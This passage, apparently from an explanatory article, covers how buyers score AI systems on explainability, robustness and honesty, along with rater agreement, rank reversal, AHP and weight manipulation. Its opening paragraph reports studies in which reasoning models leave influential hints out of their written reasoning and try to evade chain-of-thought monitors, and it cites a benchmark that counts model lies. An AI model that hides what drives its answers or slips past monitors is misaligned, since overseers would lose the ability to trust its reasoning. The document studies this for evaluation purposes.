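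Modern language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation of the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and a model can easily leave out a hint that it can use without working anything out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative on tasks too hard to solve without it. A buyer who gives a system high marks for its visible reasoning on hard problems may therefore learn little about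 how it makes simple decisions.

User studies find that an explanation can help with one task and hurt another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when it would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

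Explainability ratings of 80 for system P and 60 for system Q are incomplete without a specified task. If the buyer's staff will use explanations to catch errors, the relevant test is to give them outputs with known errors and count how many they catch with and without the explanations. The result is measured in errors caught, whereas the ratings have no unit.

### Agreement between raters

Most buyers will not run such a trial and will ask a panel to rate the explanations instead. Whether the panel's scores mean anything depends partly on whether its members agree. Simple percentages overstate this, because two people who approve of nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

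κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each accept 90 explanations out of 100 and give the same verdict on 82. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. The same correction applies to automated judges. Ren and colleagues report that their automated classification of lies agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. If 40% of the answers were labeled as lies by each method, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa about 0.72.

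For larger panels and graded ratings, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which can count a disagreement between "poor" and "good" as more serious than one between "fair" and "good". Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff suggests relying on values of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

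Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a panel useless, because random differences average out. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if the reliability of a single rater is r = 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81. Public tenders tend to have small panels, so their average scores may still be quite noisy. The formula also assumes the raters are judging the same thing. If the engineers and lawyers on a panel want different things explained, adding more of both only makes the average of two different attributes more stable.

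Agreement among raters doesn't make their ratings valid. Even if a panel unanimously prefers system Q's explanations, its ratings may reflect how well Q writes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to rate explanations and separately tested whether the explanations helped them predict what a model would do. The ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found something similar for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The models' explanations often led people to expect answers the models didn't give, and plausible-sounding explanations were no more reliable.

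### Overlap with general capability

Some safety scores may largely repeat what capability tests already measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on capability tests into a single score and found that it correlated highly with results on many safety tests. One of these was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which developers had often presented as a test of honesty. Scores on it at first fell as models got larger, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, but rose again in still larger models.

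If an honesty test mostly rewards knowledge, a weighted sum that also includes accuracy counts capability more than once. A buyer who gives each score a weight of 0.3 may have given capability a weight of 0.6.

The objection is stronger against claims of progress in safety research than against a buyer's use of a score. If a more capable system really gives fewer dangerous answers, the buyer benefits whatever the cause. The two or three models a buyer is considering can also differ in ways that a correlation across many models doesn't predict. But the buyer can't treat a high score as evidence that the supplier worked on safety.

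MASK was partly a response to this problem. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with the headline honesty score. The negative correlation comes partly from small models without consistent beliefs, which can't lie by the test's definition. Excluding those examples weakened the correlation, and it disappeared when the testers also ran each prompt ten times. The more cautious conclusion in the announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* is that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

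*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent project, ran the test on seven newer models. Most fitted the earlier trend relating honesty to computing power, but two were much more honest than it predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy. The trend line is uncertain because it relies on estimates of the computing power behind closed models. Still, the difference in honesty among the most capable models is hard to explain by capability alone, which suggests that developers' training choices matter.

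A model's tendency to guess also seems fairly separate from its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. A buyer who already scores accuracy would learn more from the hallucination rate than from another test of knowledge, provided the number of wrong answers is reported with it.

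## How adding a rival can change the winner

Even a buyer who has solved every measurement problem can get a result that depends on who else competes. Suppose the figures for systems P and Q are all sound, but this time the buyer scores robustness relatively, with the common price formula:

robustness score = 100 × lowest rate in the competition / system's own rate

When the weights are equal and only P and Q compete, P wins by 80 to 73.3. A third supplier then enters system R, which has a rate of only 2% but an explainability rating of 5.

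| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 60 | 80 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Robustness score without R | 100 | 66.7 | |
| **Total without R** | **80** | **73.3** | |
| Robustness score with R | 50 | 33.3 | 100 |
| **Total with R** | **55** | **56.7** | **52.5** |

Q now wins. R came last, and nobody retested P or Q.

Q's lead on explainability is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 points in both rounds. P's lead on robustness is worth 0.5 × 100 × m × (1/4 − 1/6), or about 4.2m, where m is the lowest rate in the competition, in percent. This is 16.7 points when m is 4, but R's entry lowers m to 2 and P's lead to 8.3 points, which is less than Q's 10. Q overtakes P once m falls below 2.4. A rival with a rate below 1.2% would win whatever its explainability, so a losing rival can put Q ahead of P only if its rate is between 1.2% and 2.4%.

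Halving every existing robustness score has the same effect on P and Q as halving the weight on robustness. The buyer announced equal weights, but once R enters, explainability counts twice as much as robustness when comparing P and Q. The formula also breaks down if a rival has no recorded failures, which can easily happen in a small test. Every other system then gets zero for robustness, and the rival's own score is 0/0, which is undefined.

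On the absolute scale with anchors at 0% and 20%, Q still beats P by 75 to 70 after R enters with a score of 47.5. Each robustness score depends only on the system's own rate, so adding R doesn't change the scores of P and Q. *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues, 2022) gives the same reason why absolute scoring can't cause rank reversal. This doesn't show that Q should win, because different anchors could favour P. The buyer also has to fix the anchors before seeing the bids, because moving them to fit the systems on offer would make the scale relative again.

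### Belton and Gear's example

The classic example of rank reversal involves the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), devised by Thomas Saaty. AHP seems well suited to attributes without a unit, such as explainability, because judges only have to compare systems two at a time on each criterion. As Saaty explains in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, a judge answers 1 if the two are equal, 3 if one is moderately better, 5 if strongly, 7 if very strongly and 9 if extremely. If system Q gets 3 against system P, P gets 1/3 against Q.

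When the judges' answers are consistent, they give each option a relative value, such as 1, 9 and 1 for three options. Each option's score on that criterion is its value divided by the sum of all three. When the answers conflict, the method uses the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons as a compromise. Judges compare the criteria in the same way to get the weights, and each option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

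In 1983, Belton and Gear, in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, presented three options, A, B and C, with three equally weighted criteria and perfectly consistent answers. They then added a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B. Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, reprint the figures:

| Option | Relative values | Total without D | Total with D |
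|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8 | (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.45 | (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) / 3 = 0.37 |
| B | 9, 1, 9 | (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) / 3 = 0.47 | (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) / 3 = 0.29 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | (1/11 + 1/11 + 1/18) / 3 = 0.08 | (1/20 + 1/12 + 1/27) / 3 = 0.06 |
| D | 9, 1, 9 | | 0.29 |

B ranks first among the three systems, but adding D puts A first. This happens because D raises the divisors from 11 to 20 on the first criterion, from 11 to 12 on the second and from 18 to 27 on the third. The increases are largest on the first and third criteria, where B is strong, so the existing scores fall by 45% and 33% there. They fall by only 8% on the second, where A has a big lead.

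Adding an option that isn't a copy of an existing one can also change the ranking. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two options, A and B, tied at 0.5 and adds a third that is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. Adding this dominated option puts A ahead of B, 0.38 to 0.35.

### Other formulas with the same fault

Under min-max scoring, the UK Treasury's light-touch method, P and Q tie at 50 because each gets 100 on one criterion and 0 on the other. If R enters, P wins by 61.7 to 50. If S enters instead, with an explainability rating of 30 and an attack success rate of 20%, Q wins by 93.8 to 80. S is worse than both P and Q on both criteria, but its attack success rate stretches the robustness scale so much that the difference between 4% and 6% hardly matters.

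TOPSIS, a method common in academic work on choosing suppliers, measures how close each option is to an imaginary ideal with the best value on every criterion, and how far it is from an imaginary worst case. It first divides each criterion's values by the square root of the sum of their squares. The ideal, the worst case and the divisors all come from the competing options. With equal weights, P beats Q by 0.58 to 0.42 on the TOPSIS index. Adding R leaves P ahead, but adding S puts Q ahead by 0.90 to 0.81.

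Many AI leaderboards use average win rates, which measure how often a model beats each rival across the tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Three models rank in the order 1-2-3 on four tasks, 2-3-1 on three and 3-1-2 on two. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and tie for first place. Adding a fourth model that ranks immediately behind model 2 on every task gives model 2 nine more wins but model 1 only six, so model 2 then leads by 19 to 16.

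A near-copy therefore helps the original under win rates, whereas an exact copy hurt it in Belton and Gear's example. A supplier that knew a leaderboard used win rates could gain by also submitting a slightly worse version of its model.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a reversal in real results. They ranked 15 older models on a history test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as win rates. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others and finished last, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

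### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

All these formulas violate a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the order of two options to depend only on how each criterion compares those two, and not on how any criterion ranks a third. The condition is famous from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow considered rules that turn several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of the following:

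- It gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of any two candidates is independent of the others.

Zhang and Hardt apply this to AI benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Win rates meet the second and third conditions by design, so they fail independence. Adding a weak model can therefore change the order at the top of the leaderboard.

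A buyer can avoid rank reversal by using a weighted sum of absolute scores, which keeps P and Q in the same order whichever other systems enter. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers benchmarks that combine rankings, which Zhang and Hardt call ordinal, and not those that average numerical scores. However, the buyer must decide how many points of robustness a point of explainability is worth. Zhang and Hardt also warn that when scores are averaged, a task scored on a larger scale can dominate the total.

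Majority voting between criteria also compares two models independently of the other options, but it can produce cycles. In one of Gordienko and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. With an odd number of metrics, cycles can't occur if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's scores peak at one model and fall steadily on either side of it. Arranging them by size might work, with the smallest model scoring highest on speed and a larger one on accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of their tests on small groups of models. It wouldn't decide between P and Q, which win one criterion each, and it ignores how large the differences are.

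### Saaty, Dyer and the value of a copy

Saaty considered some rank reversals reasonable. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty describes a woman choosing between two hats. She gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6, and prefers hat A to hat B by 0.6 to 0.4 because A is more stylish. Then the shop assistant finds a second copy of A. She might now meet someone wearing the same hat, so she switches to B, which leads by 0.51 to 0.24. Saaty argues that a method that always preserves rank cannot account for this change.

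Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the method's rankings "arbitrary". Dyer objected to the assumption that people can set the criteria's weights without regard to the options' scores. As Schoner shows, a weight converts points on one criterion into points on another, so it has to fit the units of both. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores changes the units whenever an option is added or removed, so the old weights no longer fit. Buyers can't express in numbers whether robustness matters more than explainability until they specify how much of each they mean.

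The hat example doesn't really answer this. When the second copy of A appears, the woman stops judging A and B equal on rareness and favours B 6 to 1. Any method that includes rareness as a criterion, including absolute scoring, would reflect that change. In Belton and Gear's example, no judgement changes. Schoner concludes that people who value scarcity should make it a criterion. Saaty rejects this elsewhere. He argues that the number of other options can't be a criterion because options would then depend on one another, though the hat example uses rareness as one.

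AI buyers could easily be offered the same model twice, because developers often sell through several cloud companies. Suppose a buyer is comparing chatbots A, B and C, and then receives an offer for D, which is B from another reseller. If the buyer needs only one chatbot, adding D is no reason to switch from B to A. A second source for B may even be an advantage, since the resellers might compete on price. A buyer who wants two chatbots, so that one attack can't defeat both, should avoid buying B twice, but that is a reason to compare pairs of chatbots, not to rate B lower on its own. A model that few others use also has some safety value, because attackers may put less effort into it, but the number of resellers in the tender is a poor guide to how many customers use B.

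Under Schoner's test, a reversal is justified only if it persists after the newcomer has gone. A diner who doesn't trust an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak, then hears that it also serves frogs' legs. The diner infers that the chef must be good and switches to salmon, and still wants salmon if the frogs' legs sell out. Similarly, R's supplier might describe a new attack that turns out to break P. The buyer would rightly mark P down, and R's withdrawal wouldn't restore P's score. R's actual effect on the totals fails the test, because P returns to first place as soon as R withdraws. At most, the buyer learned from R that a rate of 2% is achievable. That might make a buyer stricter about robustness, but the formula made robustness count for less.

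Saaty is more persuasive when he argues that comparisons have to come before fixed standards. Absolute scoring requires the buyer to know what counts as good, and people who have visited few restaurants don't have firm standards for the next one. Similarly, buyers of AI systems can't easily say what an excellent explanation would look like. A buyer can accept this argument and still use absolute scoring by first comparing some existing systems, using what it learns to set the anchors, and then keeping them fixed.

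Saaty also accepts that preserving rank seems fair when there are many options and the decision-maker doesn't control which ones appear, as in university admissions. Buyers in public tenders usually don't control which systems are entered, so his reasoning gives some support for absolute scoring there. A company that draws up its own shortlist has more control, and Saaty would find it reasonable to let the ranks change. But whoever draws up the shortlist could then influence the winner by adding a system with no chance of winning. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify where it is suitable.

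### The ideal mode and other repairs

AHP's own fix is the "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) cites it in reply to critics. It prevents the change of winner in Belton and Gear's example. Adding D, a copy of B, doesn't change the best score on any criterion, so B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without D.

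Comparing every system with the best one doesn't by itself solve the problem of P and Q. Dividing the lowest attack success rate by each system's own rate already does this, and P and Q still changed places because R became the new best. Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, note that Belton and Gear proposed a new way of normalising scores in 1983. According to Barzilai and Golany, Belton and Gear's method also allows reversals once a score passes a certain threshold.

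Saaty therefore adds the condition that the original ideal stays fixed and a better newcomer can score above it. With P's 4% as the reference, R gets 200 for robustness. P stays ahead of Q, but R now wins with 102.5 points to P's 80, even though its explanations are almost useless. If R had been there from the start, the reference would have been 2% and Q would have won. In a public tender, the buyer opens the bids together, so no original set of systems can provide the ideal. The buyer would have to choose the reference rate beforehand, which would turn the formula into an absolute scale.

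*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) describes another repair, which adjusts the weights whenever the divisors change. In Belton and Gear's example, the three equal weights become 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 when D enters, and B still leads A, 0.32 to 0.31. The method is mathematically sound but awkward for public buyers, who have to announce the relative importance of their criteria before they know who will bid.

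Barzilai and Golany propose multiplying scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, the total is the square root of explainability times robustness:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without R | √(60 × 100) = 77.5 | √(80 × 66.7) = 73.0 | |
| With R | √(60 × 50) = 54.8 | √(80 × 33.3) = 51.6 | √(5 × 100) = 22.4 |

R's entry multiplies P's and Q's totals by the same factor, so their order can't change. But multiplication requires ratings with a true zero, which a panel's explainability ratings don't have. Subtracting 30 from every rating would leave the gap between P and Q the same but make Q the winner. Weighted sums of absolute scores don't have this problem, because the subtraction would lower each total by the same amount.

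### How often reversals happen

A single example proves that a formula allows rank reversal but doesn't show how often it happens. Belton and Gear picked their numbers to make the point. A losing rival can put Q ahead of P only if the rival's rate falls in a fairly narrow range, and if P's explainability rating were 70, no losing rival could do it. The frequency of reversals depends on how close the leading systems are and which rivals are likely to enter. Using data from 303 Dutch tenders, Schotanus and colleagues found reversals in about one in five tenders without quality thresholds when they added fictional losing bids, but in only about one in 40 when they removed real bids scored with a curved relative formula.

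## How weights decide the winner and can be manipulated

Absolute scoring keeps a losing rival from changing the order of P and Q, but the buyer still has to choose the weights, and these can change the order just as easily. On the scale with anchors at 0% and 20%, P scores 60 for explainability and 80 for robustness, while Q scores 80 and 70. If explainability has a weight of w, robustness has the remaining 1 − w, and the totals are

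P = 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w

Q = 80w + 70(1 − w) = 70 + 10w

Q wins whenever w, the weight on explainability, exceeds one third. With equal weights, Q wins 75 to 70, but when w is 0.3, P wins 74 to 73. Anyone who knows the scores and can set w can therefore choose the winner without changing any measurement.

### A weight is an exchange rate

With equal weights, one point of explainability makes up for one point of robustness, which on this scale is 0.2 percentage points of attack success rate. If explainability has a weight of one third, each point makes up for half a point of robustness, or 0.1 percentage points. Q's 20 extra points of explainability then offset 2 percentage points of successful attacks, which is the gap between 4% and 6%. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) interprets the weights in country and university indices the same way.

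People usually set weights by asking how important each criterion is, but they can't answer that until they know the range of the scores. Suppose a buyer thinks one fewer lie per 100 test questions is worth 2 points on a 100-point explainability scale. If the honesty scale runs from 50 lies per 100 questions to none, the whole scale is worth 100 points of explainability, so the two criteria should have equal weights. If it runs only from 10 lies to none, it is worth 20 points, and honesty should get one sixth of the total weight, even though the buyer values each avoided lie the same.

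Official advice doesn't always mention the range. One template in the UK government's *Bid Evaluation guidance note* (2021), written for the previous procurement regulations, has team members compare criteria in pairs and vote for the more important one. Each criterion's share of the votes becomes its suggested weight. In the worked example, three people compare solution quality, transition approach and price, and price gets 2 of the 9 votes, or 22%. The team doesn't have to estimate whether the bids are likely to differ in price by 1% or 50%.

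### Swing weighting

The standard remedy is swing weighting, which *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls the critical element of the method. Keeney and Raiffa advocated weights tied to the range of the options in 1976, and Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, built swings into a simplified procedure. The buyer takes four steps:

1. Imagine a system at the bottom anchor on every criterion. Here, that means an explainability rating of 0 and an attack success rate of 20%.
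2. Pick the criterion you would most like to raise to its top anchor, and give that improvement, or swing, 100 points.
3. Rate every other swing against it, so that one worth half as much gets 50.
4. Divide each number by the total to get weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the buyer would choose to cut the attack success rate from 20% to 0% first, and rates that swing at 100 and the swing in explainability at 60. Explainability's weight is then 60/160, or 0.375, and Q wins by 73.8 to 72.5. If the buyer rates the explainability swing at 40 instead, its weight falls to 0.29 and P wins by 74.3 to 72.9. Few people could confidently say that 60 is right and 40 is wrong, so although swing weighting makes the question meaningful, the answer may still be too rough to settle a close contest.

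In Edwards and Barron's SMARTER variant, the buyer only ranks the swings, and each criterion gets the average of all the weights consistent with that ranking. With two criteria, these averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so P wins by 75 to 72.5 if the buyer ranks the robustness swing first.

### Experiments on changing ranges

If a criterion's range halves, its weight relative to the others should halve too, but in experiments people adjust the weight much less. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found too little adjustment with both methods tested. On an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34, according to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), which lists eight studies of the question.

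How people are asked makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

Other studies found almost no adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and changing the ranges had a negligible effect on the weights. Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of their six experiments. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, which people could not relate to anything they knew. Explainability ratings may be nearly as unfamiliar to a buyer of AI systems, who might then pay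 more attention to the range than someone renting an apartment would. No study in Monat's list tested this.

Monat's example of a car purchase shows how much damage a partial adjustment can do. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, but relative scoring stretches this small difference over the whole scale, so that the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the dearest 0. Multiplying Monat's scores by three sets of weights gives these totals:

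| Adjustment of the weights | Weight of price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index of 0.62) | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier is $200 cheaper than the Accord and worse in every other respect, but it still wins when the weights are only partially adjusted, as Fischer found happens with swing weighting. Monat designed the example to produce a bad result, and accepts that in many decisions a poor adjustment doesn't change the outcome.

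Researchers disagree about the remedy. Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the experiments in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, according to Monat, advised analysts to avoid methods that rely on judgements of importance. Monat argues instead that if people already have a range in mind and won't abandon it, the evaluator should build the scale on that range and keep the importance weights. Monat adds that using swing weights on such a fixed scale would correct for the range twice. That seems wrong, because the swing between two fixed anchors enters the calculation only once. But the experiments support choosing anchors close to the range buyers have in mind.

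### Setting the weights to get a chosen winner

All of these methods assume that the buyer wants the right weights. In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018) assume that the person setting the weights wants a particular result. They calculate the best and worst rank each option can reach under any weights, then search for the weights that produce the desired ranking with the least total change from an honest starting point. If the starting point is equal weights, P's supporters would need to move just over 0.17 of weight from explainability to robustness to rank P above Q.

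In their main example, Dong and colleagues ranked 50 universities using real scores on six criteria. Only two universities could come first, whatever the weights, and one of these could also fall to 47th. Another university ranked second with equal weights but 25th when nearly all the weight went to academic performance per head. But no set of weights could lift the universities ranked 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th to 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th.

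A system that another system dominates can never win outright, whatever the weights. Some systems that no rival dominates can't win either. Suppose system T has an explainability rating of 69 and an attack success rate of 5.2%, which gives it 74 for robustness. T is easier to explain than P and harder to attack than Q. But P and Q average 70 for explainability and 75 for robustness, both higher than T's scores. T's total is therefore below the average of P's and Q's totals under any weights, so at least one of them beats it. In general, a system can reach first place under some weights if and only if no blend of its rivals' scores beats it on every criterion. The buyer can't purchase a blend of P and Q, though, and might reasonably prefer T as a compromise, which no choice of weights can express.

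Dong and colleagues favour the ordered weighted average as a defence against manipulation. It applies the weights to each option's best score, second-best score and so on, whichever criteria these come from. With this method, the university that could finish anywhere from 1st to 47th could fall no lower than 10th. The method would suit P and Q badly, because a buyer who cares most about resistance to attack could not give it extra weight. In descending order, P's scores are 80 and 60 and Q's are 80 and 70, so Q would never score lower than P, whatever the weights.

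Later models add more realistic conditions. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) studies a group in which changing members' original weights has a cost. *Robust Strategic Weight Manipulation Model with an Application to Environmental Assessment* (Wang and Ji, 2023) considers interest groups that set weights deliberately.

Methods that rely on pairwise comparisons, such as AHP, have a similar weakness. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (2023) shows how to find the table of comparisons closest to the original in which two chosen options tie. A slight change to one entry then puts either of them ahead. The values of the other options stay the same, so the rest of the ranking would give an observer little reason for suspicion.

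This work shows what a manipulator could do if they knew all the scores and could choose any weights. It gives no evidence of how often buyers do this.

### Splitting a criterion

Someone who can't set the weights directly may still be able to change them by choosing the list of criteria. Suppose the buyer splits robustness into resistance to three kinds of attack, and each system's three scores are identical. If all four criteria are then weighted equally, explainability's weight falls from one half to one quarter, and P wins by 75 to 72.5. Splitting explainability into three instead would raise its weight to three quarters, and Q would win by 77.5 to 65.

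This can happen unintentionally. Equal weights are a common default, and a technical team may list more criteria for an attribute simply because more tests exist for it. Fairness has many established metrics, so it could easily take weight from explainability this way.

People are also prone to this when they judge weights themselves. In a 1988 experiment, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that people gave more weight to the more detailed parts of a set of criteria, an effect called the splitting bias.

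The voting template in the UK government's guidance has the same weakness. Suppose three voters all consider robustness more important than explainability. Robustness gets all 3 votes and a weight of 100%. If the team splits explainability into two parts, robustness gets 3 votes against each part, for a total of 6. But the vote between the two parts gives explainability 3 votes, which raises its weight to 33%. With three parts, its weight reaches 50%, enough for Q to win, although no voter has changed their mind. The UK government does warn buyers to consider the effect of subdivisions and avoid double counting, and it lets the team revise the weights after the vote.

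A better procedure is to weight the main criteria first and then divide each weight among that criterion's parts. If robustness keeps its weight of 0.5, each of its three parts gets one sixth and Q wins by 75 to 70 again. The buyer still has to decide what counts as a main criterion. Resistance to leaking private data, for example, could be part of robustness or a separate criterion, with reasonable arguments for both.

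### Stated weights and actual influence

A criterion's influence on the result also depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8 and price 0.2, but all bids score between 70 and 75 for quality and between 40 and 100 for price. Quality can then shift a total by at most 4 points, and price by up to 12. The UK government's guidance warns that if most bidders tend to receive the same quality score, price may decide the contract even though quality has the higher weight.

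Paruolo and colleagues measure influence by a criterion's main effect. This is the share of the variance in the totals that would disappear, on average, among options with the same score on that criterion. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the main effect of criterion i is

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of its scores. They imagine a dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the totals, and the other two criteria share the rest.

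The dean could rescale all three criteria to have the same variance, but correlation would still matter. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the main effects are 66% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications. These figures add up to more than 100% because correlated criteria share part of their effect. A researcher might fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, despite the equal weights.

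*Ratings and rankings* examines six published indices and finds some large gaps between a component's weight and its influence on the total. In a 2008 ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components the same weight, yet holding one constant would have reduced the variance in the totals by 67%, and holding the other constant would have reduced it by 9%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, weights from 11% to 33% made little difference, because all four indicators ranked the countries in much the same way. For most of the indices, no set of positive weights could have given the components their stated importance.

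Overlap between criteria is another concern. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) examines the Global AI Index, in which the media company Tortoise ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. Research had the largest weight, 0.26, and a correlation of about 0.85 with both development and commercial ventures. Campello and colleagues regard this as counting the same information twice. When they discounted the overlap with a formula called the Choquet integral, Canada and South Korea swapped places, as did Israel and Germany. But correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, because two attributes may tend to occur together and still both be worth having.

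For a buyer, a gap between a criterion's weight and its influence isn't necessarily a fault. If every bidder scores 90 for honesty, honesty can't and shouldn't affect who wins. Adjusting the weights to give every criterion equal influence would also bring back the problem with relative scoring. A new bidder with a very high attack success rate would increase the variance of the robustness scores, so robustness would need a lower weight, which could change the order of P and Q. The gap matters more when a rater tells the public that honesty counts for a third of the score and readers take this as a description of what separates the systems.

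### Fixing the weights in advance

Publishing the weights before bids arrive stops a panel from fitting them to the bids. This offers less protection with AI systems than with road repairs, because public leaderboards already reveal much about how the systems will score. A buyer who expects P to be harder to attack and Q easier to explain can choose between them when setting the weights. The UK government recommends discussing the weights with the market before fixing them, which also lets suppliers argue for the criteria they do well on. Its advice to test the formula on dummy bids is sensible, but a buyer could make the dummy bids resemble P and Q.

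The Procurement Act allows a buyer to publish only a ranking of the criteria. If the buyer ranks robustness above explainability, then w, the weight on explainability, must be below one half. P wins if w is below one third, and Q wins if it is between one third and one half, so the panel could still pick either. Undisclosed sub-weights give the panel similar freedom, and suppliers have challenged them in court.

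Weights fixed in good faith may also be wrong, for instance because the team never discussed ranges. The buyer can change what the weights mean by moving the anchors, which shifts the point at which P overtakes Q.

### Break-even weights

A buyer can report the weight at which the winner changes. For two systems that each lead on one of two criteria, it is

break-even weight of explainability = robustness gap / (robustness gap + explainability gap)

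For P and Q, the break-even weight is 10 / (10 + 20), or one third. If the buyer used 0.5, a reader can tell that Q would still win after a moderate change in the weights. If the buyer had used 0.35, the reader would know to ask why. Managers can also leave the weights aside and debate whether explanations rated 20 points higher are worth 2 more successful attacks per 100 goals.

The calculation doesn't show whether the weight should be above or below one third. It also assumes the scores are exact. If Q's true attack success rate were 4.5% instead of 6%, the robustness gap would shrink to 2.5 points and the break-even weight would fall to 0.11.

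With more than two criteria, there are many ways to shift weight, and a buyer who tests only a few may miss one that changes the ranking. In the Global AI Index, Campello and colleagues found that moving 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places. A supporter of either country could defend both sets of weights equally well.

### Trying all plausible weights

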